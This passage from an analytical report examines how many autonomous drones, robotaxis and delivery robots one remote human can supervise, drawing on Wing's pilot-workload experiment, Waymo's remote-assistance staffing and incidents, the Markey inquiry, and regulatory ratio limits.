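The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell often had to deal with robots one by one, but a delivery drone makes much the same kind of trip every time, so its software can handle nearly all of it. Blanks describes how the work is divided at Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. The drones plan and fly their routes, check their condition and respond to problems by themselves. The operators, whom Wing calls pilots in command, work in an office, without joysticks or a view from the drones' cameras. They watch the weather, other air traffic and the health of the whole system, and respond to alerts. Staff in each delivery area do the physical jobs, such as repositioning a drone on its charging pad.

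Extra drones might hardly add to a pilot's work if no drone needs individual attention. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested this with Wing's own pilots in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. Julie Adams, who also led the swarm study, ran the experiment, a collaboration between Oregon State University and Wing. The team expected that the number of drones would not affect performance, and concluded that it did not.

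### An hour of simulated deliveries

The only command the pilots could give the drones was to pause the service. A pause stops new departures, while drones already in the air finish their deliveries and fly home. Wing's pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but they very rarely do, and the experimenters left that command out.

Seven pilots took part, but the team dropped one pilot's results because wrong simulator settings had led him to keep the service paused for most of a session. The other six were all men. On average, they were 36 years old and had about three years' experience supervising drones. They worked at a Wing training facility with the company's own interface and simulator, so they were much closer to real operators than the students in most earlier studies.

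Each pilot had two monitors. The left one showed the drones in Wing's delivery interface, along with a text weather report. The right one had a chat channel and an air-traffic display showing the positions of crewed aircraft. The simulated area around Dallas and Fort Worth measured 37 by 20 miles, larger than the pilots' usual area.

A trial lasted 60 minutes and consisted of six ten-minute blocks, always in the same order:

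1. Normal deliveries
2. One crewed aircraft approaching
3. Normal deliveries
4. Two crewed aircraft approaching, a few minutes apart
5. Normal deliveries
6. Bad weather

Pilots had instructions to pause the service if a crewed aircraft was below a certain altitude and either inside the display's inner circle or heading for it. The experimenters designed the encounters so that pilots would need to watch the crewed aircraft but would not need to pause, because a long pause would have left no drones in the air. The weather change was the only event in the hour that called for a pause.

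The drones took off from and landed at sites called nests. In the first session, three pilots supervised drones from ten nests, and the other three supervised a similar number of drones from 24 nests. In the second session, later the same day, all six supervised many more drones from 24 nests.

| | 10 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
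| Session | First | First | Second |
| Average number of drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Highest number in flight | 33 | 32 | 96 |
| Estimated workload | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own workload rating | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Fixations on the air-traffic display | 44% | 45% | 54% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Pilots had about 90 drones in the air in the first week and 62 in the second, which gives the average of 76. The team could not find out why the number fell. Even 62 was twice as many as in the first session.

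### Low workload and a steady gaze

The workload estimates came from the same kind of algorithm as in the swarm study, but these pilots wore eye-tracking glasses, so the algorithm could estimate visual workload instead of using a constant. The average workload estimate barely differed between conditions and stayed far below 60, the threshold for overload.

The pilots' own ratings were lower still. Twice in each block, they rated seven components of workload from 1 ("exceptionally low") to 7. The team divided the total by 49, the maximum, so the lowest possible score was 7/49, or 14.3 out of 100. A score of 18.4 means that the ratings added up to about 9, when the minimum was 7. The ratings are also consistent with light work, but they could not have been much lower.

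The pilots may even have had too little to do. Adams and her team counted estimates below 20 as underload, but the limit in the swarm study was 25. In the third block of normal deliveries, pilots with fewer drones and 24 nests had an average estimate of 24.5, which would have been underload under the swarm study's limit. People who watch for rare events under such low demand tend to get worse at noticing them.

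The number of drones may have had so little effect because the pilots looked mainly at the air-traffic display. This display is for crewed aircraft, so adding drones did not give the pilots more to check there. It received 49% of all fixations and 57% of the total fixation time. Wing's interface received 21% of fixations and the weather report 3%, while most of the rest fell outside the displays. The pilots looked at the drones slightly less in the second session, when Wing's interface received 19% of fixations, down from 23% in the first.

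When one crewed aircraft approached, pilots looked more often at the part of the display where it appeared, and their estimated workload rose slightly. The rise was about the same when they supervised more drones, as one would expect if the pilot's job is mainly to look after a piece of airspace.

The number of nests seemed to make more difference to how many actions the pilots took. In the first session, the three pilots with 24 nests clicked, zoomed and consulted their materials a total of 1,031 times, compared with 544 for the three with ten nests. But individual pilots ranged from 83 to 548 actions in a trial, so one unusually active pilot could account for the gap.

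### The weather report that four pilots missed

The experimenters asked three questions in every block to test the pilots' situation awareness. After two minutes, they asked which crewed aircraft in the outer ring of the display seemed most erratic. After four and a half minutes, they asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. After eight minutes, they asked whether the pilot expected the system's operability to change in the next two minutes.

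A pilot could score well on these questions without knowing much. When no simulated aircraft was approaching, any crewed aircraft on the display counted as a correct answer to the first question. The right answer to the other two was "no" throughout the first five blocks. A pilot who named any crewed aircraft on the display, always said "no" to the other two questions and never noticed the events would still have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right, or 78%. The pilots' scores of 93 to 96% look less impressive against that baseline.

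The bad-weather block was a harder test, because "no" was correct only if the pilot had already paused the service. In the first session, the weather report changed to show high winds a little over two minutes into the block. About two minutes later, when the experimenters asked their question, four of the six pilots had not paused the service. One of the four paused it before the last question, but the other three had not by minute eight, more than five minutes after the change. The six pilots gave five correct answers out of 12 (42%) on the two questions that depended on noticing the weather.

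Seven of the eight wrong answers in the first session were to weather questions. This is hard to see in the average, which combines each pilot's two weather questions with 16 others. Adams and colleagues nevertheless describe awareness as "good to very good" in all conditions.

They attribute the weather results partly to the briefings. The first two pilots did not know when to expect a new report, while the later ones knew it would come within ten minutes of a stated time. This difference can explain at most two of the four failures. By the second session, when the report showed low cloud, the pilots had already been through the same sequence of events once. They did much better, although at least one had still not acted by minute eight.

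The display probably contributed to these failures. Wing's normal weather tools show live conditions that the experimenters could not alter, so they used a slide with a weather report in standard aviation code. In their example, "16012KT" became "17022KT", meaning the wind rose from 12 to 22 knots. Pilots had to notice a few changed characters in a report they seldom looked at. In the preceding block of normal deliveries, they had looked at it for an average of about 15 seconds out of ten minutes. The failure rate may therefore be much lower with Wing's real tools.

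Still, the pilots missed the change when they had only about 30 drones and their estimated workload was low. A workload score cannot reveal time lost to unnoticed problems, which caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

Such a delay also matters more when more drones are flying. If each flight lasts ten minutes, a service with 29 drones in the air launches about three a minute, and one with 76 launches between seven and eight. A pilot who notices the wind five minutes late would have let about 15 more drones take off in the first case and 38 in the second, though the pilot's workload could be the same in both.

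### A formula in which extra drones add little

Adams and her team also simulated the trials in IMPRINT Pro, the task-modelling program behind the workload algorithm. The program normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. They considered this unrealistic for drones that fly themselves, and replaced it with a logarithmic formula:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of watching n drones, a is the workload of watching one, r sets how fast workload grows, and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers started from the simpler expression w = a + b ln n and wrote b as a × r so they could estimate r from other measures, such as how much longer people take to search a display as objects are added. They set r at 0.5, based on the swarm study and the ASSURE research for the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

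For 29 drones, the average in the first session, ln n is 3.37 and workload is a × (1 + 0.5 × 3.37) = 2.68a. For 76 drones, ln n is 4.33 and workload is 3.17a. The formula therefore predicts an increase of about 18%, while a model in which workload is proportional to the number of drones predicts about 160%:

| Drones | Logarithmic model | Proportional model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 29 | 2.68a | 29a |
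| 76 | 3.17a | 76a |

Each doubling of the fleet adds the same amount, 0.35a, whether it grows from one drone to two or from 50 to 100. The reasoning is that people can scan a display efficiently without studying every symbol. That is plausible when the drones are behaving normally and an odd one would stand out. But if a pilot has to read each drone's battery level in turn, the time should grow in proportion to the number of drones.

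The choice of a logarithm also largely determines the result in advance. The formula cannot predict an increase of more than 29% between 29 and 76 drones, however large r is, because ln 76 is 1.29 times ln 29. The experiment would have to support the logarithmic shape before anyone could use the formula to argue that large fleets are manageable.

The workload estimates from the sensors did not support the simulation's predictions. The simulation, which also included the crewed aircraft, the weather and the experimenters' questions, predicted an average workload of 77.8 with fewer drones and 91.8 with more, both well into the overload range. The sensor estimates were about 29 in both cases, roughly a third of the predictions, and rose by only 1% with more drones.

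The simulation also wrongly predicted that the trial's highest workload, 118.7, would occur in the second session's block with two crewed aircraft, because it had the simulated pilot deal with each aircraft separately. The sensor estimate for that block, 27.2, was the lowest of the session. Real pilots could follow both aircraft on one display and did not need to act on either.

Adams and her team attribute the threefold gap between the algorithm's workload estimates and IMPRINT Pro's to the modelling tool, IMPRINT Pro, and to the lack of suitable workload models for this kind of work. The pilots' low ratings of their own workload support this explanation. But the algorithm, which produced the lower estimates, was trained on IMPRINT Pro's output for a different task, so the gap is also a reason to check the algorithm. Measuring how quickly pilots respond to unexpected events would test more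 directly whether they have spare capacity.

### Whether the results debunk the old theory

According to the report's summary, the results "debunk the traditional theory" that adding drones harms a pilot's performance. In the summary's account, that theory came from work on ground robots that needed far more help. Once each aircraft can handle unexpected events by itself, the pilot supervises the airspace, and other features of the task should matter more than the number of aircraft.

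This argument about autonomy is convincing, and it is consistent with the older formula for fan-out. If a drone almost never needs individual service, its neglect time is very long, so the formula also gives a very large fan-out. The maze robots and Wing's drones differ in the quantities the formula uses.

The experiment is evidence against workload growing in proportion to the number of drones. Proportional growth would have raised the workload estimate from 29 in the first session to about 76 in the second, but it stayed at 29. Even with only six pilots, this result makes such a large increase very unlikely, provided that the algorithm tracks workload at all.

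A modest increase is much harder to rule out. The logarithmic formula gives an 18% rise, which would have taken the estimate from 29 to about 34. Practice could have hidden a change of that size, because every pilot had the larger number of drones in the second session. In the first session, estimated workload fell by 6 to 10 points between the first and third blocks of normal deliveries as pilots learned what to expect.

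The averages for these blocks hint at such an effect:

| Block of normal deliveries | Fewer drones (first session) | More drones (second session) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32.9 | 30.7 |
| Second | 27.2 | 28.6 |
| Third | 24.9 | 27.7 |

At the start, workload was higher with fewer drones, but by the third block it was almost 3 points higher with more drones. This reversal could be chance. It could also have happened because pilots supervised the smaller fleet first, so unfamiliarity with the experiment added workload early in that session, while the extra drones added a little throughout the second. Giving half the pilots the larger fleet first would have helped to separate these effects.

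Other conditions changed between sessions along with the number of drones. Three of the six pilots went from ten nests to 24, and all six had different crewed aircraft and weather. The team attributes the pilots' higher number of fixations in the second session to the two crewed aircraft being farther apart.

The report gives a power of 0.89 for detecting a medium effect with six pilots, but that figure is for an interaction, a difference between groups in how something changes over repeated measurements. Six pilots can reach it only if each contributes several dozen largely independent measurements. A test of whether a pilot's average workload is higher with more drones has only about a 17% chance of detecting a medium effect with six pilots. For the comparison between ten and 24 nests, with three pilots in each group, the chance is about 8%.

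Some of the tests treat closely related measurements as independent, an error called pseudoreplication. The test for differences in how workload changed within a block had 531 and 2,655 degrees of freedom, which reflect the amount of independent information assumed in a test. The first number comes from dividing ten minutes into seconds, (10 − 1) × (60 − 1) = 531, and the second is 531 × 5, where 5 is the number of pilots minus one. But the measurements are not independent, because a pilot's workload is almost the same from one second to the next.

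This test found a very small but significant increase with more drones in the block with two crewed aircraft (p < 0.001). The most severe correction for related measurements would reduce the degrees of freedom to 1 and 5 and raise the p-value to about 0.3. Without a correction, tiny effects look certain, which works against the team's conclusion. The missing correction also means that neither these significant results nor the claim that they establish how small the effects are deserves much weight.

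An equivalence test with a limit of, say, 5 workload points would suit the team's hypothesis better. The report doesn't give each pilot's average, so readers can't run the test.

The experiment measured workload, awareness and attention, and "performance" is also a broad word for these. Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research* goes further, saying that the number of aircraft and the unexpected events had little effect on "actual performance". The only action pilots had to take in each trial was to pause the service for the weather, and most did not do so promptly the first time. Reporting how long each pilot took to pause would have given the most useful measure of performance, but comparing fleet sizes would also have required a different order of trials, because the larger fleet always came second.

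### Four aircraft over a wildfire

The Oregon State team has since emphasized what pilots have to do more than how many aircraft they supervise. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025) models a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a city. According to its abstract, the number of drones had a small effect on workload, and other visual and cognitive demands seemed to explain most of the changes. This is a useful hypothesis, but it isn't a second test of the Wing result, because a model's result depends on how its builders relate workload to fleet size. A logarithmic relation, for example, would make the effect small by assumption.

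A wildfire experiment gives better evidence that the task matters, because it involved people. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes certified pilots who each supervised four large simulated aircraft dropping water or fire retardant. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, but the pilot had to command each take-off, listen to radio instructions and repeat them back. The airport had no control tower, so the pilot also had to keep the four aircraft clear of others nearby, sometimes by changing a route while another instruction was coming in.

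The wildfire pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations. Their performance got worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from distant places. The article gives no figures or number of participants, so it shows only the direction of the effect. Wing's pilots, by contrast, had their lowest estimated workload in the equivalent block, with about 76 drones. They mostly had to watch, while the wildfire pilots had to change routes and talk on the radio.

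In July 2025, Adams presented the Wing results at NASA's Langley Research Center to a group from government, industry and universities that works on how several pilots can share responsibility for many aircraft. The meeting summary by the m:N Working Group (2025) is more cautious than the original report and says that the number of drones and nests "may not" affect performance. Adams also compared several uses of drones and named communication requirements as the main cause of changes in workload and performance.

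The Wing experiment could not test that explanation because it left out most of the communication pilots handle at work. Pilots did not talk to staff at the nests, and their only duty on the chat channel was to watch it. Adding a few calls from nest staff to some trials, with both small and large fleets, would show how much of the spare capacity remains when pilots also have to answer staff.

At the same meeting, Mike Politowicz of NASA described a procedure for when one aircraft needs individual attention. The operator hands the faulty aircraft to a colleague, who can concentrate on it while the first operator continues to supervise the rest. This requires the colleague to have time to spare and enough information to take over quickly.

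### From the simulator to daily service

Companies already use very different numbers of drones per pilot. A pilot at Flytrex, which competes with Wing around Dallas, watches up to ten drones at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article. He once brought a drone back safely when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. This is more hands-on than pausing the service, and it depends on noticing one drone's situation quickly. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports a simulation with one operator for three of the autonomous aircraft that Wisk is developing.

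Wing is allowed many more drones per pilot. In Australia, one pilot may oversee up to 50 drones in the air, according to Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows up to 100 per pilot in the United States, but it requires observers who watch the surrounding airspace and does not cover paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. The pilots in the experiment had to spot approaching aircraft on a display by themselves, which makes it a harder test in that respect.

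The number of drones per pilot matters more as the service grows. Wing and Walmart have completed more than a million deliveries and want to serve customers from over 270 locations by 2027, according to EMARKETER's *Walmart and Wing aim to reach 40 million US consumers via drone*. AVweb's *FAA Reviews Wing Drone Delivery Expansion In Houston* reports that Wing has proposed up to 75 nests in that city, with as many as 400 deliveries a day each. At that maximum of 30,000 deliveries a day, about 417 drones would be in the air at any time if each flight took ten minutes and deliveries were spread evenly over 12 hours. Wing would need 42 pilots on duty if each supervised ten drones, or five if each supervised 100.

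Adams and her team plan a second phase that varies features such as the size of the area and how varied its terrain is. Weather would be a good addition, because a pilot covering a larger area is more likely to face different conditions in different places. Pausing the whole service would then stop deliveries where the weather was still good, so the pilot would need to decide which nests to pause. Pilots with more nests would have more of these decisions to make, even if every drone still flew itself.

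## Robotaxis: about 70 remote staff for 3,000 cars

Operators at Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned, like Wing, by Alphabet, wait for a car's software to send a question, answer it, and then take a question from another car. Unlike Wing's pilots, who spend their shifts watching an area of sky, they have no assigned area or cars to watch. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

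The ratio may have changed a lot since then. Waymo served six US cities in February. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas with Waymo's driverless service on 1 September, but the company does not disclose its exact fleet size.

### Answering a car's question

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and the other six companies replied by letter. Waymo's letter describes a request roughly like this:

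1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. Its software stays in control of the driving.
2. The system assigns the request to a free operator who is certified for that type of question.
3. The operator reviews the situation and sends an answer or suggests a path.
4. The car's software uses the advice or rejects it, and the operator returns to the pool.

Some requests are only about whether a car is clean, while others are for a way round an obstacle. Cars get an answer within seconds on average. Waymo also says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

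Some of the 70 operators belong to a more experienced team that deals with collisions, police and towing, which can take much longer. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an operator in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Requests have to wait far less often when 70 people share them than when each person is assigned 43 cars. If each operator spent half their time answering their own 43 cars and requests came at random, about half the requests would arrive while the operator was busy with another car. If the 70 operators were just as busy but shared all the requests, fewer than one request in a million would arrive while all of them were occupied.

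Most of the lost time in Cummings and Mitchell's study came before operators noticed trouble. In this system, the car's software has to detect trouble instead. If the software makes an error with high confidence, it sends no question, and no operator is watching the car.

Many of the 3,000 cars are also parked or charging at any time. Waymo's fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in total each hour. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour while moving, about 1,600 would have been moving at a typical moment, or 23 per operator.

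### How many questions 70 people can answer

Waymo doesn't publish how many requests its operators answer or how long each takes. Their capacity can still be roughly estimated by assuming that they are busy half the time, below the 70% limit on utilisation.

| Time per request | Requests answered per hour | Per car per hour | Per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12,600 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| 30 seconds | 4,200 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
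| 2 minutes | 1,050 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

In the middle row, each operator answers 60 requests an hour, so 70 operators answer 4,200. The last column uses Waymo's figure of 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. On these assumptions, 70 people could support the fleet even if rides averaged 1.75 requests each.

But the calculation spreads the requests evenly over the hour. If 800 cars sent a request at the same moment and all 70 operators were free, the operators would answer 140 a minute, and the last car would wait nearly six minutes. If the rest of the fleet already took up half the operators' time, the last car would wait more than 11 minutes.

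### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that they can cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

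Waymo (2026) filed a timeline with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help rose far above their usual volume. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so 1,593 is not a count of cars waiting for an operator.

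*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took over two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another car was already blocking firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

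Waymo also blamed the surge for the slow hotline, according to the county transport authority's (SFCTA) summary of a city hearing. Dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. An event that stops many cars is likely to lengthen hotline waits and leave the people who need those cars moved with less time to wait.

The published figures don't fit the simple staffing calculation. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request, all within two hours, operators would have received 3,500 requests an hour. At 30 seconds each, operators who were otherwise busy half the time could still have answered 4,200 an hour, so no lasting backlog should have formed.

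At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. The requests may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, only some of the operators may have been certified to answer them, or cars may have sent several requests at the same junction. Traffic jams may also have led to additional requests. If each request took three minutes and 35 operators were available, they could have answered 700 an hour. With 1,000 requests an hour, the backlog would have grown by 300 every hour. Without the actual figures, nobody outside Waymo can tell how close the company was to its limit on an ordinary day.

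The outage also complicates Waymo's statement that most requests resolve themselves, because according to its filing, cars unsure about a dark signal wait until an operator has dealt with the request. Requests that hold up a car require far more staff than those the software can drop after a few seconds, and an average over both kinds would hide this difference.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). The city's filing partly supports him, because dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline in June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. But the cars' software also contributed in December by sending confirmation requests that Waymo has since decided it can reduce.

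### More staff or fewer questions

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. It also has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Such an alert could have helped in December, although Waymo might still have been slow to pause the service. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo staff told the hearing they had held off pausing it because their protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.

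KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not tell the hearing how many extra people it had hired. Where it is safe, removing a type of question is probably a better remedy than adding staff, because it works immediately and for any number of cars. It does not help with unforeseen problems, so spare staff and an early decision to pause the service still matter.

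The order in which operators answer requests may also matter. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car in the middle of such a queue achieves nothing until the car in front moves, so a system that treats each request separately could waste operators' time when it is scarcest.

Later incidents had other causes. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Having more remote operators would not have recharged those cars. On 31 March, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis had stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan because of what police called a system malfunction, The Express Tribune (2026) reports.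 One passenger saw a message on a screen saying that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone, according to AP. A company that staffs only for its cars' requests for remote help can still have too few people to answer passengers or collect vehicles.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, how long messages take to travel, and how they manage fatigue. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that none of them disclosed how often staff intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation.

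The companies gave different reasons for withholding the number. Waymo calls it a trade secret in its letter and says that requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. May Mobility argues that the figures could mislead because companies don't measure them in a standard way. This is a fair objection to comparing today's figures, but agreeing on a definition would solve the problem. The most useful figures for judging staffing would be how many requests people actually answer, how long each takes, and the longest waits at the busiest times.

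Motional came closest to giving a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share is now about 6%. Its cars now need help with different things, but they may not need less help overall, because a share can fall while the total stays the same.

The companies were more open about delays and working hours. The delays below, in milliseconds (ms), are for a message travelling one way:

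| Company | Delay | Shifts and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | 12 hours, with lunch and other breaks |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | About 8 hours, including 80 minutes of breaks |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | 7.5 hours of active work, with three set breaks |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff abroad | About 9 hours, with extra breaks when tired |
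| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | Regular breaks, hours not given |

Markey's report treats the differences in delay as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 4 metres in that time. The report acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An operator who takes several seconds to study a picture adds far more delay than the network does, and some cars in San Francisco waited for minutes. The companies' figures in milliseconds do not measure these waits.

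Delay matters more at Tesla, because its operators can drive the cars remotely. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and can't then exceed 10. An operator driving one car can't help any others. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its staff have a tool that prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but they have used it only in training.

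Zoox gave the most useful reply on workload. It monitors how busy its operators are in real time, and if necessary it calls in more staff, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. The last option means Zoox can adjust the size of its fleet during the day according to how much help the cars need. Zoox doesn't say how busy operators must be before it takes these steps.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

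All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. In his report, Markey doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The incident is described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for this. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its operators the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and a car behind it then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody crashed.

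The car had behaved correctly until the operator answered. Its software is supposed to reject unsafe suggestions. In an example from Waymo's letter, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is approaching. That check works when the sensors can detect the danger. Here the car had sent the operator a question its software could not answer confidently, and because the stretch of road was empty, the software had no basis for rejecting the operator's answer. A second operator's opinion, or a rule that the car stays put while it still detects something like a stop arm, might have kept the car from acting on the wrong answer.

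Markey asks whether the operator had a US driving licence and whether network delay played a part. Both explanations are less likely because the operator was in the US. Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines, and messages to its US centres take about 150 ms. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a delayed image would not easily explain the answer. The operator may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly, or may have seen other cars drive past and assumed the signals were off. The NTSB has not published what the operator saw or how long they looked.

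The NTSB's investigation is still open, and Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The NTSB is also investigating a similar incident on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). Waymo had already told regulators in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 cars for a software update after earlier cases, so the update did not end the problem.

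One wrong answer is not enough to calculate an error rate. If operators answered 100,000 requests a week and got one in 10,000 wrong, they would still make ten mistakes a week. Most would probably be harmless, such as a wrong report that a car is clean. A useful error rate would therefore have to separate questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do.

### The operators' attention and workload

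None of the seven letters gives a measured workload, an error rate or the results of a situation-awareness test. Waymo checks its operators' accuracy and handling time, and says that its wellness programme assesses "cognitive overload", but it doesn't explain how or report what it has found. Tesla has software meant to detect inattention. An outside company, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's programme in 2025, including its training, and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines, but a programme can follow them and still have too few staff when many cars need help at once.

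The hours are long enough for fatigue to matter. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, over four hours longer than Tesla's active working time, but they work only three or four days before a similar number off. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The letters contain no evidence that one arrangement keeps people more alert than another.

Answering requests also strains attention differently from watching a fleet, because an operator who takes 60 questions an hour has to understand 60 unfamiliar scenes, each within seconds. The software chooses each scene, so the operator may need extra time to work out what is happening, as some people did in the maze experiment. Measuring handling time may also encourage operators to look less carefully, even if the company penalises mistakes.

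Waymo already trains operators by playing back real events, so it could safely test them by showing recorded scenes with known answers at a slow, normal and hectic pace and counting the errors. Eye tracking would show whether people who missed a school bus's stop arm had looked at it. The results would help Waymo decide whether operators need a clearer picture, a better question or more time for each answer.

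### Delivery robots on pavements

In Seoul, Woowa Brothers' Baemin robots, small vehicles that deliver food along pavements, covered 99.2% of their distance without human intervention over two years of commercial service. These are the company's own figures, which Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, takes from *The Korea Times*. As interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original number, the number of robots one operator can supervise rose from two or three to more than 20.

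The two changes are consistent. If each intervention takes as long as before, an eighth as many interventions per robot would allow one operator to supervise eight times as many robots, or between 16 and 24.

The 99.2% figure is less useful for planning staff because it measures distance, while staffing depends on the operator's time. A robot moving at 5 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes to travel a kilometre, and 0.8% of that distance is 8 metres. If those 8 metres are a busy crossing where the operator needs a minute, the robot takes up about 8% of the operator's time, so one person could serve at most 12 robots. To keep up with 20, an operator would have to spend less than 5% of their time on each robot on average.

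These operators can drive a robot remotely, as Tesla's can drive a car, but a robot waiting on a pavement usually does less harm than a car waiting at a junction. A delivery company can therefore let its robots wait longer for help and give each operator more robots than would be safe with cars.

Serve Robotics, an American company, announced in December 2026 that new software had cut interventions by a third and made its robots over 50% faster in crowded places. The higher speed may offset some of the reduction in interventions. If the cut is per kilometre, a robot travelling 50% faster would need help as often per hour as before (2/3 × 1.5 = 1). The company would complete more deliveries with the same staff, but each operator could not supervise more robots.

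## Rules on how many vehicles one person may supervise

Regulators can keep a company from giving its operators too many vehicles in broadly three ways. They can set a maximum number per person, require that operators be able to oversee the vehicles effectively, or make the company prove that its operators perform well enough. Some rules combine these approaches, and rules on other subjects, such as radio calls, can limit the number indirectly.

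### Setting a number

In the United States, section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations prohibits anyone from flying more than one small drone (under 55 pounds) at a time, or acting as pilot in command or visual observer for more than one. The FAA can waive this limit, and it has given Wing a waiver for up to 100 drones per pilot. Companies can also deliver goods under Part 135, a set of rules written for small airlines. Tim Beglau of the FAA told the m:N Working Group in July 2025 that seven operators were doing so.

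China's Ministry of Transport set a higher limit for robotaxis, of three cars per remote safety operator. Its trial guidance of December 2023 lets fully driverless taxis use remote operators if the city government agrees. New Zealand also had a limit of three for crop-spraying drones, according to the regulator's representative at the July 2025 meeting.

An inspector can check a numerical limit on vehicles per person by counting, and a company cannot avoid it by arguing that its software is unusually good. A limit of one vehicle per person, with waivers, has the further advantage that the company has to justify each extra vehicle in advance and the regulator can attach conditions.

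But it isn't always obvious which cars to count. Under China's ratio, which doesn't depend on how often cars need help, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 operators on duty in February 2026, when the company had about 70. If only moving cars counted, roughly 1,600 by the earlier estimate, it would have needed about 530.

The number of drones per person depends on who is counted. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, described a show in which two pilots flew 600 drones. That is 300 drones per pilot, or about 86 per person if the four observers and the project manager are included. Hately also said that going from one operator to two had caused confusion in some operations where the roles were less clear. A company could therefore meet a stricter ratio by adding a second person, yet supervise its drones less well.

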